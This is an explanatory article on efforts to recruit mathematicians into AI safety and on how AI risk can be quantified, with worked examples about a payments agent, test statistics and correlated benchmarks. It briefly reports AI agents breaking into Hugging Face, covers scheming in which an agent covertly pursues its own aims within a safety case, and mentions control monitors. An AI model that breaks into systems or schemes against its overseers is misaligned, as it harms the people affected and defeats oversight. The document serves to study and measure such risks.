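# Why mathematicians are being recruited into AI safety, and how far AI risk can be quantified

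## Who is recruiting mathematicians into AI safety, and what are they asked to do?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, ranging from a payment to the wrong account to human extinction. In 2026 several new institutes, charitable funders and AI companies began recruiting professional mathematicians into the field. One of the new institutes, the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), plans to develop methods for quantifying AI risk. Most of the other recruiters want mathematicians to produce definitions, proofs, and theories of what AI systems have learned.

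### Networks, agents and safety work

Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed set of arithmetic operations that combine them with an input, such as a question or an image, to produce an output. Engineers set the parameters by training the network. They start from random values, run the network on an example, score how far the output is from the one they wanted, and use an automatic procedure to shift every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. They repeat this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers choose the examples, the scoring rule and the arithmetic, but they don't choose what the parameters end up encoding and can't simply read it off afterwards.

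*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue also contained many numbers, but its engineers could have explained exactly what each one meant. Researchers who study trained networks are nowhere near being able to do that, so the makers of a network find out what it will do mostly by running it and watching.

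An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task, whereas early chatbots only answered a prompt. For example, a company might give an agent access to its bank account and ask it to pay the suppliers. The agent opens each invoice, finds the matching order, decides whether the amounts agree and sends the transfer, with nobody approving each step. If a chatbot misreads an invoice, somebody may catch the error in its answer, but a payments agent will already have sent the money by the time anybody looks at its mistake.

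Safety work on such systems takes several forms. Evaluators test what a system can do and where it fails. Alignment training is meant to shape its goals and conduct as well as its abilities. Interpretability researchers try to work out what its parameters encode. People who work on control assume that the system may misbehave anyway, and build monitors and restrictions around it. Theorists try to define words like "goal" and "safe" precisely enough to prove things about them, and the recruiters want mathematicians mainly for this work.

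### Invitations before 2026

Mathematicians were already being brought into AI safety in the 2010s, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, held workshops at which they worked on logic and decision theory for idealised agents. In November 2023 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, set out a research area called "Mathematics for Safe AI". *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might be the way to ensure that powerful AI behaves as intended. ARIA has funded small projects as well as large ones, and its *Mathematics for Safe AI* page lists 15 exploratory projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, on subjects ranging from verifying computer hardware to extracting an AI system's hidden knowledge. In August 2026 ARIA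 moved the whole area into a broader one, "Trust Everything, Everywhere", without cutting any active funding.

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a programme of seminars on AI safety from 3 November to 12 December 2025. According to the institute's *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*, risk was a large part of the motive, because people understand so little of what neural networks do that they struggle to assess the downsides of adopting them quickly. The organisers, Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, added that many mathematicians wanted to contribute but had no clear way to do so.

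The participants then heard mostly about the theory of learning and of agents. Marcus Hutter lectured on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that acts optimally in an environment it knows nothing about. Several speakers discussed singular learning theory, which uses algebraic geometry to study which solutions a learning process tends to reach. Vanessa Kosoy gave seven talks, several of them on how an agent should learn when reality lies outside every hypothesis it can represent. Of about thirty sessions, only one, Liam Carroll's "Math of Psychometrics & Evaluations", had a title about measuring AI systems. Very little of the six weeks was spent on assessing risk directly, though the theory may well help with that one day.

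That same autumn, the research nonprofit PIBBSS and Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, were taking applications for a six-week residency. They hoped the residents would go on to raise philanthropic money and start their own research groups.

### Tsimerman and MAISI

In 2026 AI began to change mathematics itself. In May OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that one of its models had made an important finding in geometry. Jacob Tsimerman, a University of Toronto professor who had tried the problem himself, called the result "a really impressive piece of work" (Hemmadi, 2026, *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*).

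In July Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, a central problem in number theory. At a press conference afterward, he announced that he would go to San Francisco to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, reports that he is leaving the university, while Hemmadi reports that he is taking leave from it. Tsimerman said that no question today matters more than AI safety, and that he could work on it best from inside a company that builds the systems. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, questioned the fit, comparing the move to hiring Lionel Messi as a project manager.

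Tsimerman was already interested in AI risk a year before he received the medal, when he co-wrote "A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence". The paper describes scenarios in which all or nearly all of humanity dies, some because people use or misuse AI and others because AI escapes human control.

MAISI launched in the second week of September, with Tsimerman as co-founder and scientific director. Hemmadi reports that it plans to bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. The first US$10 million comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to the effective altruism movement. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026), the first full semester begins in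 January 2027 and the institute has no parent university or company. It will still run much like a mathematics department, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures. When speed matters, its members will skip peer review and release results as lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman told the magazine that MAISI "would be thrilled to be scooped", an unusual thing for a mathematician to say about open problems.

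Hemmadi's briefing of 8 September quotes the phrase "precise, robust, and reusable methods", but the stated purpose of those methods, to quantify the risks of AI and prompt ways of dealing with them, is Hemmadi's paraphrase. Tsimerman puts more emphasis on understanding how AI systems work. He raised with Be Giant the question of how to look at "the pile of numbers that a neural net has inside it" and extract what it has learned and how it makes decisions. His November essay, *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help* (Tsimerman, 2026), likewise presents mathematics as a way to understand the theoretical foundations of a technology rigorously. Understanding how a network makes decisions would presumably help in estimating how often it will make bad ones, but explaining a system and estimating its risk are different jobs, and a mathematician arriving in January could reasonably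 expect to start on either.

### What the other recruiters ask for

The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start it. Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds human abilities in every area. Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. She lectured at the Sydney programme in December 2025 on using interactive proofs to build trust in machine learning.

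The founders of RESI want systems that are "safe by design". Researchers would first state exactly what property a system must have, then invent a mechanism that achieves it under explicit assumptions, and analyse the guarantee before anyone deploys the system. The founders also want impossibility results, because if researchers prove that no mechanism can achieve a goal, they know the goal must be restated. They also want to know whether guarantees survive when people combine systems. For example, the builders of the payments agent might prove that it pays only approved suppliers, and another team might prove that a separate program approves only suppliers with a valid contract. Someone would still need to prove that both properties hold when the two programs send each other messages and a fraudster sends messages to both.

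RESI's possible working groups cover verification and delegation, modular architectures, incentives, cryptographic mechanisms and legal mechanisms. The list does not include estimating a failure rate, so this work is some way from risk quantification. The founders call testing crucial for finding failures, but they hold that no amount of it can establish that an important class of failures is absent. They describe their own work as a complement to evaluation.

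Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, wrote the most detailed of the invitations, *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), dated 13 September. It is for working mathematicians who know nothing about AI safety, and it is organized by mathematical field so that readers can go straight to their own. Levine points logicians and game theorists to cooperation between AI systems, probabilists to agency, algebraists to the concepts that networks learn, and analysts and geometers to the dynamics of training. Each part ends with at least one open problem, and an online repository, MAIS, collects these problems, along with research agendas and unpublished manuscripts. For the dangers themselves, Levine refers readers to Xiaoyu He's exposition of existential risk for mathematicians.

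Levine wants AI to be legible, steerable and cooperative. A system is legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. They now rely heavily on reading the text a system writes while it reasons, as investigators did after AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Levine notes that newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down. A system is steerable to the extent that simple interventions while it runs change its behaviour predictably. The present technique, activation steering, directly alters the network's internal numbers and is often unreliable. AI systems are cooperative if many of them, dealing with people and each other, produce broadly good outcomes, so researchers cannot assess cooperativeness by inspecting one system alone.

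A theorem that Levine recounts gives a fair idea of the work. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the theorem, the players are computer programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic, a standard system of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. When two FairBots play each other, the proofs seem circular, because whether each program cooperates depends on what it can prove about the other.

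The two FairBots cooperate because of a theorem in logic by Martin Löb. Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "there is a PA proof of φ". Löb's theorem is that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes φ true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. As long as PA proves only true facts about what the programs do, FairBot also can't be exploited, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

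The argument assumes that FairBot can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. A version that only considers proofs up to length k cooperates with its copy once k is large enough, and the first open problem in Levine's invitation is essentially how large k must be. Given a proof of □φ → φ that takes k symbols, how many symbols might the shortest proof of φ need? A good bound with explicit constants would give a specific proof length that is enough for cooperation. That number would count the symbols in a proof, so nobody could use it to work out how often a payments agent sends money to the wrong place.

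Levine divides the making of an AI system into five stages: define the behaviour you want, measure it, train, test and deploy. His example is an invented tool for proving inequalities. Its designers measure the share of benchmark problems it proves within a time limit, and the share is high. But mathematicians who use the tool are disappointed, because the benchmark was full of short template problems and they need one hard lemma. The tool also passes the final test, but only because the test problems reuse the same forms as the training problems. Levine counts scoring rules and the construction of harder tests as mathematics in their own right, and this is the part of his invitation closest to risk quantification. However, he proposes to define and measure legibility, steerability and cooperativeness, which are properties of systems, and does not propose to estimate the probability of a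 harm.

Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, is recruiting for its own research teams through the Anthropic Residency. The programme accepts professors in quantitative disciplines, technical founders and senior engineers, and requires no background in machine learning. Applications closed on 22 November 2026. Placements last between six weeks and six months, with pay at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000. Residents get a mentor, a computing budget and time for study, and the company hopes they will stay in AI research afterwards, there or elsewhere.

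Anthropic's reason for wanting senior people is that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing matters more as models improve. The residents, though, will work on problems that Anthropic's researchers have outlined. Potential mentors include the leaders of its alignment training, alignment science and stress-testing teams. A mathematician who takes this route can expect to run experiments on frontier models, whereas Levine's reader needs only pen and paper to begin.

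Programmes for people earlier in their careers ask for little besides mathematical ability. Iliad's *Announcing* (2026) invited applications to a three-week course in Berkeley in August, with applicants selected by "estimated mathematical strength". The theory track at MATS, a mentored research fellowship, asks for fluency with proofs and a willingness to work on problems where finding the right formalisation is part of the task. In Toronto, the Fields Institute's *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* on mathematics for AI safety runs from September to December 2026, with room for 60 students. Yevgeny Liokumovich teaches the course, which has a University of Toronto course number.

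### The mood of the profession

Recruiters are approaching mathematicians at a time when AI has unsettled their field. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) observe that AI can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help, and that mathematicians could no longer practise in the old way even if progress stopped today. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, written after AI had helped to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, Braverman (2026) describes "a mix of fascination and unease" about an advance that would once have brought only excitement. In *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, Avigad (2026) thinks the future feels "dangerously uncertain" for students and early-career researchers, but is himself fairly optimistic. By November people were calling the upheaval the "mathocalypse". *Following the “mathocalypse,”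 mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) covers a discussion at MIT that also touched on "AI vegans", mathematicians who decline to use AI at all.

*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a mathematician's post, gives a darker account. It describes colleagues "mentally spiralling" over whether their life's work still matters, and senior people leaving for AI companies, some without having thought about the risk of extinction for even five minutes. These accounts are individuals' impressions, several of them from eminent people, and do not show how many mathematicians feel this way. They do suggest that some people now moving into AI are leaving a profession they think is in trouble, whatever they believe about safety.

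Two public statements on different subjects followed within days of MAISI's launch. In one, a declaration published on 11 September, 25 Fields Medallists objected to the way AI companies are pushing into mathematics. Tao (2026) presented the declaration on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, and *Le Monde* ran the French version under a headline about the profound divergence between the companies' aims and those of the mathematical community.

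On 16 September, forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, about existential risk from AI. Green (2026) introduces the letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* and responds to the common suspicion that such warnings are hype from AI companies. He argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves how fast AI is developing, and that what they see should worry people. Terence Tao supported the letter but was not eligible to sign because he had worked with the AI industry. That restriction makes it harder to dismiss the signatories as promoting the companies' interests.

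Recruiters give several reasons for wanting mathematicians. Tsimerman told Be Giant that nobody yet has the right ideas for making a safe superintelligence, and that mathematicians are comfortable working where the answers are unknown. The founders of RESI point to cryptography, where researchers replaced a cycle of breaking and patching with exact definitions of security. They believe there is only a limited time to do the same for AI before its basic architecture and norms settle. Levine argues that preventing harm from AI is partly a mathematical problem, though he leaves it to philosophy, economics and politics to settle what AI ought to do and who decides. He also argues that mathematicians have a duty to ask which theorems would do the most good, because they already contribute to what AI companies build: their students become AI engineers, and their theorems become the engineers' tools.

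## What does it mean to put a number on AI risk?

In finance, "risk" often means uncertainty about an investment's return, which may be better or worse than expected. Safety engineers use the word only for harm, as does the European Union's AI Act, which regulates riskier AI systems more heavily. Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The Act does not specify how to combine them, and the European Commission had still not presented a method of calculation when Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) examined the question in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*.

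Engineers have an older and fuller definition, which grew out of work on nuclear power. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, divided risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how much damage would it do? The analyst lists every scenario, meaning every course of events that might end in harm, with a probability and a damage beside it. In symbols, the risk is the set

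R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its damage. Kaplan and Garrick insist that the risk is the whole list, and that a single number calculated from it is too small to replace it.

### How an average hides a disaster

Many engineers reduce the list to a single number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives the usual method, which is to multiply the yearly probability of a scenario by its damage to get an expected loss in euros per year.

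Suppose a payments company runs an agent that handles one million tasks a day, and it can choose between two versions. The first sends $100 without authorisation on one task in 1,000. The second makes an unauthorised payment on only one task in a billion, about once every 1,000 days, but that payment is $100 million, which is everything the company has. Both versions lose $100,000 a day on average. The company would notice the first version's losses within minutes and could budget for them or fix the fault. With the second version, it would probably lose nothing in the first year, but the first unauthorised payment would bankrupt it.

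Kaplan and Garrick prefer a risk curve, which shows, for each size of loss, how often losses at least that large occur. The curve for the leaky version starts at 1,000 losses a day and falls to zero just above $100. The curve for the ruinous version stays near zero, at one loss per 1,000 days, but extends to $100 million. The curves cross, so neither risk is simply greater than the other. To rank them, the company has to decide how much worse it is to lose $100 million once than to lose $100 a million times, which it can't determine by measuring the agent.

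*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that in AI research, average performance does not describe what matters when a few rare events could do most of the damage. Nuclear regulators, for example, require several layers of protection and want an explicit analysis of the uncertainty in any estimate of the remaining risk, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

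A list of scenarios also leaves out whatever its writers fail to imagine. Critics raised this problem with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of American nuclear accidents. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category called "other" and estimating its probability from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. That fact is much more informative for a reactor design that has operated for decades than for an agent that the company installed last month, which has had very little time to fail.

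AI testing concentrates on the harms that people have already thought of. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases. Of these, 170 test for known kinds of failure with triggers chosen in advance, and only two look for failures nobody has foreseen. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

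### Four kinds of number

When people quote a number for AI risk, they may be answering any of four quite different questions. For the payment agent, with invented answers, these are:

| Kind of number | Question | Possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate per use | On what share of its tasks will the agent send money without authorisation? | One in a billion |
| Worst-case bound | Whatever invoices arrive, within a stated set, how much could the agent send without authorisation in a day? | Never more than $10,000 |
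| Yearly frequency of a harm in society | How many times a year will agents like this one bankrupt a company by sending money without authorisation? | Twice |
| Credence about a one-off event | How likely is it that unauthorised payments by AI agents will shut down a national payment system before 2035? | 2% |

The company can check a failure rate by running the agent on more tasks of the same kind and counting the failures. Five unauthorised payments in the first month would be so unlikely at a true rate of one in a billion that they would show the claimed rate was wrong, or that the tasks had changed since the measurement. A month with no unauthorised payments would be much weaker evidence for the claimed rate, because an agent that failed ten times as often would still have a 74% chance of producing one. Statisticians express what a clean record establishes as a confidence bound, which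 here is an upper limit on the failure rate, computed from the data by a method that gives a correct limit in, say, 95% of repetitions.

A system's failure rate in a safety test can differ from its failure rate in use. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or only on the share of cases a system passes or fails. Some benchmark designers call this share a probability, but Yu and colleagues recommend "empirical rate" because it describes how a system handles one set of prompts. To better approximate real use, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a system fails to refuse by how common such requests are. If the payment agent pays 2% of the forged invoices in a test, and one real task in 100,000 involves a forgery, it will pay a forged invoice about once every five days. This estimate will be too low once fraudsters learn which forgeries work and send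 more of them.

A worst-case bound covers every input in a stated set, however rare, so one counterexample refutes it. If the bound is $10,000 a day and a single invoice from the set gets the agent to send $10,001, the bound is false. An invoice from outside the set can't refute the bound, but it may do just as much damage. Tests can establish the bound only if they cover the whole set, so engineers usually need a proof. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks.

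How often a harm occurs in society each year depends on much more than the agent. It also depends on how many companies use the agent, how hard criminals try to fool it, and whether banks can recall the money in time. Touzet and colleagues therefore treat an AI system's score on a capability test as an input to a risk estimate, and object when developers present it as the estimate itself.

Insurers can check their estimates of how often floods happen against the floods that occur. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because they have not happened. Estimates for rare disasters would take a long time to check anyway. If disasters happen once a century on average, the chance of a decade without one is about 90%, and if they happen once a decade, it is still 37%. A decade without a disaster would therefore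 do little to show which rate is right, and by then people would be using quite different AI systems.

A credence is a person's degree of belief, stated as a probability. Kaplan and Garrick illustrate this with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. If you are as confident that your horse will win tomorrow as you are of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower, your credence is 0.632. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats such a probability as a statement about the assessor's beliefs, given what the assessor knows. The best-known credence about AI is P(doom), the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), people disagree about which outcomes count as doom, and there is no standard method for estimating P(doom).

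A single outcome can't show a credence to be wrong unless the credence was 0 or 1. If AI agents shut down a payment system in 2031, a forecaster who gave that a 2% chance may just have been unlucky. Some errors are visible before the outcome is known. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than "extinction or permanent disempowerment" has made a mistake in logic. A forecaster's record can also reveal bad credences, since about one in fifty of the events they give a 2% chance should happen. For extinction, the record has to come from forecasts about other things, because nobody would be left to score the forecast if extinction happened.

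Some of these numbers can be calculated from others, which makes them easy to confuse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time to a total H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that time is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. By the same formula, an agent that fails on one task in a billion and does 365 million tasks a year has an H of 0.365 for the year and a 31% chance of failing at least once.

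A salesperson could quote "one in a billion" for this agent and a regulator "31%", and both would be right. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that are allowed to choose how to measure risk use that choice to get their systems into a lower legal class than the systems belong in.

The formula also works backwards, from a probability to a hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* starts with a 75% probability of catastrophe, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and gets a total hazard of 1.386. The algebra is correct and the result looks like a rate, but it is still a credence because nobody has counted any such catastrophes.

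### Chance and ignorance

The 31% is based on the assumption that the company knows the agent's failure rate. Even when the rate is known, whether the disaster happens this year is a matter of chance, like the next toss of a fair coin. Uncertainty about the rate comes from ignorance, and evidence can reduce it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said there was no risk in reaching in, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. The snake's presence was not a matter of chance, and the man could have discovered it by looking.

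Treating ignorance as chance can give the wrong answer. Suppose the engineers can't tell whether their agent recognises one kind of forged invoice. If it does, it fails on one task in 10 billion. If it doesn't, it fails on one in 100 million. They give each possibility 50%, so the average failure rate is about five in a billion tasks. If the rate were known to be exactly that average, the chance of at least one failure in a year would be 84%. For these engineers it is only about 50%, the average of a 4% chance if the agent recognises the forgery and a 97% chance if it doesn't.

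Suppose that 1,000 companies run the same agent, each on a million tasks a day. If they knew that the average rate was the true one, they could expect about 840 companies to have a failure in the year. Given what the engineers know, the number will be close to either 36 or 974, because every company runs the same agent and so has the same weakness. Running more copies averages out chance but not ignorance of the true rate. An insurer covering all 1,000 companies would need to know which kind of uncertainty it faced.

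Kaplan and Garrick separate how often losses happen from how much the analyst knows by giving a probability to each possible frequency. For example, an analyst might be 90% confident that losses above $1 million occur no more than once in ten years.

Most of the uncertainty about advanced AI is ignorance, according to Touzet and colleagues. There is little historical data, outside researchers often can't examine a system's parameters, and even its makers can't interpret them. If engineers could look inside the payment agent and see whether it recognises the forgery, they would know which of the two failure rates applied.

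### Precise, robust and reusable

Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant reports what MAISI means by "precise, robust, and reusable methods", so any definition is an interpretation, and MAISI's members may mean something else.

On one reasonable reading, putting a precise number on AI risk means specifying the event, the set of situations, the time span, the assumptions and the uncertainty. "The payment agent is 99.9999% safe" specifies none of these. A precise claim would be that, with 95% confidence, the current version of the agent will send money without a manager's approval on fewer than one in a million tasks over the next 30 days, for invoices like those of the past six months and assuming that fraudsters do not change their tactics. The event needs the most careful definition. Gasiola and colleagues observe that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous unless you say what the 40% is a percentage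 of.

A number can have all of this and still measure the wrong event. Suppose the company counts payments with no approval on file, and a fraudster persuades the agent to write the approval itself. The payment has no real authorisation, but it isn't counted because an approval is on file, so the measured rate does not rise. Yu and colleagues find a similar gap in safety tests, where halving a system's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

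A robust number stays nearly right when the assumptions are slightly wrong. Suppose the agent misreads one invoice in 10,000, and a second program, which checks every payment, misses one error in 10,000. If the two fail independently, a bad payment gets through on one task in 100 million. But if one misread invoice in 100 is confusing enough to fool both programs, a bad payment gets through on about one task in a million, 100 times as often. An estimate that changes this much after such a small correction is not robust, even if the company states it precisely.

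Jackson and colleagues report that most current models of AI risk assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. They suggest that decision-makers can sometimes rely on a ranking when they can't rely on a number. Two risk models may give very different estimates of the yearly damage but still rank the same precaution as the most helpful. However, a claim can be robust and still be too weak to be useful. "The agent fails on no more than half its tasks" would remain true despite almost any mistake in the assumptions, but it would allow 500,000 unauthorised payments a day.

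A method is reusable if it carries over to the next model, or its results combine with others, without anyone redoing the work. Suppose a company has a sound bound on its agent's failure rate, and then the supplier replaces the underlying model. The bound still describes the old agent, which is no longer in use. The company may be able to reuse its test procedure, but it needs a new bound.

A bound can last longer if it applies to something other than the model. The company might put a small separate program in front of the bank that rejects any payment without a manager's digital signature. A proof that this program works doesn't involve the model, so it still holds when the model is replaced. But the safeguard assumes that the agent can't get the signing key, and the company should check that assumption again whenever a more capable model arrives.

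Researchers can also share parts of their risk models. Jackson and colleagues point to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the steps computer attackers take, as a source of common parts that different groups could use. Nothing equivalent exists yet for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives an example of results that can be combined, in part of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. The claim is that the probability of harm without human malice is below 1 in 20,000. This limit is split equally, with 1 in 40,000 for mistakes and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent covertly pursues aims of its own. A separate safety case is to cover mistakes, and its writers can add their result without changing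 the work on scheming. The sum is a valid upper limit even if mistakes and scheming tend to occur together, because adding the probabilities, unlike multiplying them, does not require independence.

However, both limits must refer to the same uses and the same time span. If one team calculated its 1 in 40,000 per year and the other per task, the sum would be meaningless. For an agent that does a million tasks a day, a limit of 1 in 40,000 per task would allow 25 failures a day.

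## How much can be learned from counting failures in tests?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose the payments company gives its agent 3,000 test tasks, and the agent never sends money without authorisation. Like a month of use without failures, this result is consistent with a range of failure rates, and a short calculation gives the highest.

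Call the true failure rate p. Assume for now that the company draws its test tasks at random from those the agent will meet in use, and that the tests are independent, so that one result does not change the chances in another. The agent then passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, such a run would be an extraordinary piece of luck. Statisticians usually reject every p that would make the clean record less than 5% likely. The highest p they keep satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

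p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For more than a few dozen tests this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand formalised this "rule of three" in 1983, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests of whether AI systems give harmful answers. After 3,000 clean tests, the payment agent's failure rate could still be as high as 0.001. At a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 1,000 unauthorised payments daily.

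| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Clean tests needed | Time the agent takes to do as many real tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8 years |

If the tests turn up one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two failures, to about 6.3/n. The company will probably want to fix the fault, but then it has a new agent and has to start counting again.

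Repeated testing also raises the chance of passing by luck above the 5% allowed. An agent that fails on one task in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If the company keeps making changes that don't help and testing again, it has about an even chance of getting a clean record within 14 rounds. Kaur recommends that developers publish their sampling strategy and decision criteria before they test, which would make such retesting harder to hide.

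Kaur also calculates how much a clean record should change your mind. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. Suppose you are unsure whether a system responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts or to 0.5%. A clean record is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate, so it is strong evidence. If you are unsure between 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record is only 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so you learn very little from it. You would learn slightly more from exactly one harmful answer, which is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. Kaur therefore thinks existing benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

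### Related tests

Suppose the company made its 3,000 tests from one forged invoice by changing the supplier's name and the amount. An agent that recognises the forgery will probably pass nearly all of them, and one that doesn't will fail most of them. The company has learned little more than it would have from a single test.

The correlation between two results, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. If every pair among n results has correlation ρ, their average has variance (σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], where σ² is the variance of a single result. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on comparing AI systems by people's preferences, starts from this formula. The average of independent results would have variance σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent tests that would give an equally precise average:

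n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If the correlation ρ between test results is 1, any number of tests provides only as much information as one. Even if ρ is 0.01, 3,000 tests provide only as much information as about 97 independent tests, and running more can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or 100.

Test designers more often write several groups of related questions. If each group has m questions and the groups are unrelated, m replaces n in the formula's denominator. For example, the company might write 120 forgeries with 25 variants of each. If ρ is 0.1 within each group, its 3,000 tests are worth 882 independent ones. Putting 882 into the rule of three raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.34%, or from 1,000 unauthorised payments a day to 3,400.

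Kaur calls this substitution a heuristic because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a clean record. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which gives each forgery its own failure rate. With that model, the limit for these tests is about 0.2%, or 2,000 payments a day. The heuristic overcorrects here, but ignoring the correlation would make the agent look twice as safe as the tests can show.

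Some real benchmarks have much stronger correlations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests how well AI systems recommend maintenance for industrial machines. It has roughly 5,000 questions, about 45 for each underlying rule. Across 30 AI models, results on questions from the same rule had an average correlation of 0.9, so the full set gave about as much information as 130 independent questions. Accounting for this correlation raises the margin of error for a model that scores 75% from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

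Weak correlations can matter too if the groups are large. MMLU-Pro, which tests the general knowledge of large language models (LLMs, the kind of network behind chatbots), has 14 subjects with about 859 questions each. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models ranked next to each other on this test. The median correlation within a subject was only 0.001, yet it raised the number of questions needed to separate two models by a factor of 1.88. For one pair, whose difference came mostly from particular subjects, the factor was 31.5.

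Repeating a question usually provides much less information than asking a new one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI models judged the same answers ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Evaluators don't always know which of their questions are related. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group prompts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the prompts' meaning) and use a statistical model to infer the number of groups. On tests of how well AI systems resist hostile prompts, their method reduced the average error of the performance estimates by 4% to 73%.

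Counting trials is harder still when attackers adapt as they go. If an expert sends the agent 100 forged invoices, basing each on how the last one fared, Kaur counts this as one trial. That trial may still provide strong evidence. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails, that is as much evidence of safety as 4,400 prompts that cause no harm would be when choosing between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. Evaluators need to know both percentages, though, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report even the first, which they could measure by attacking a system they know to be unsafe.

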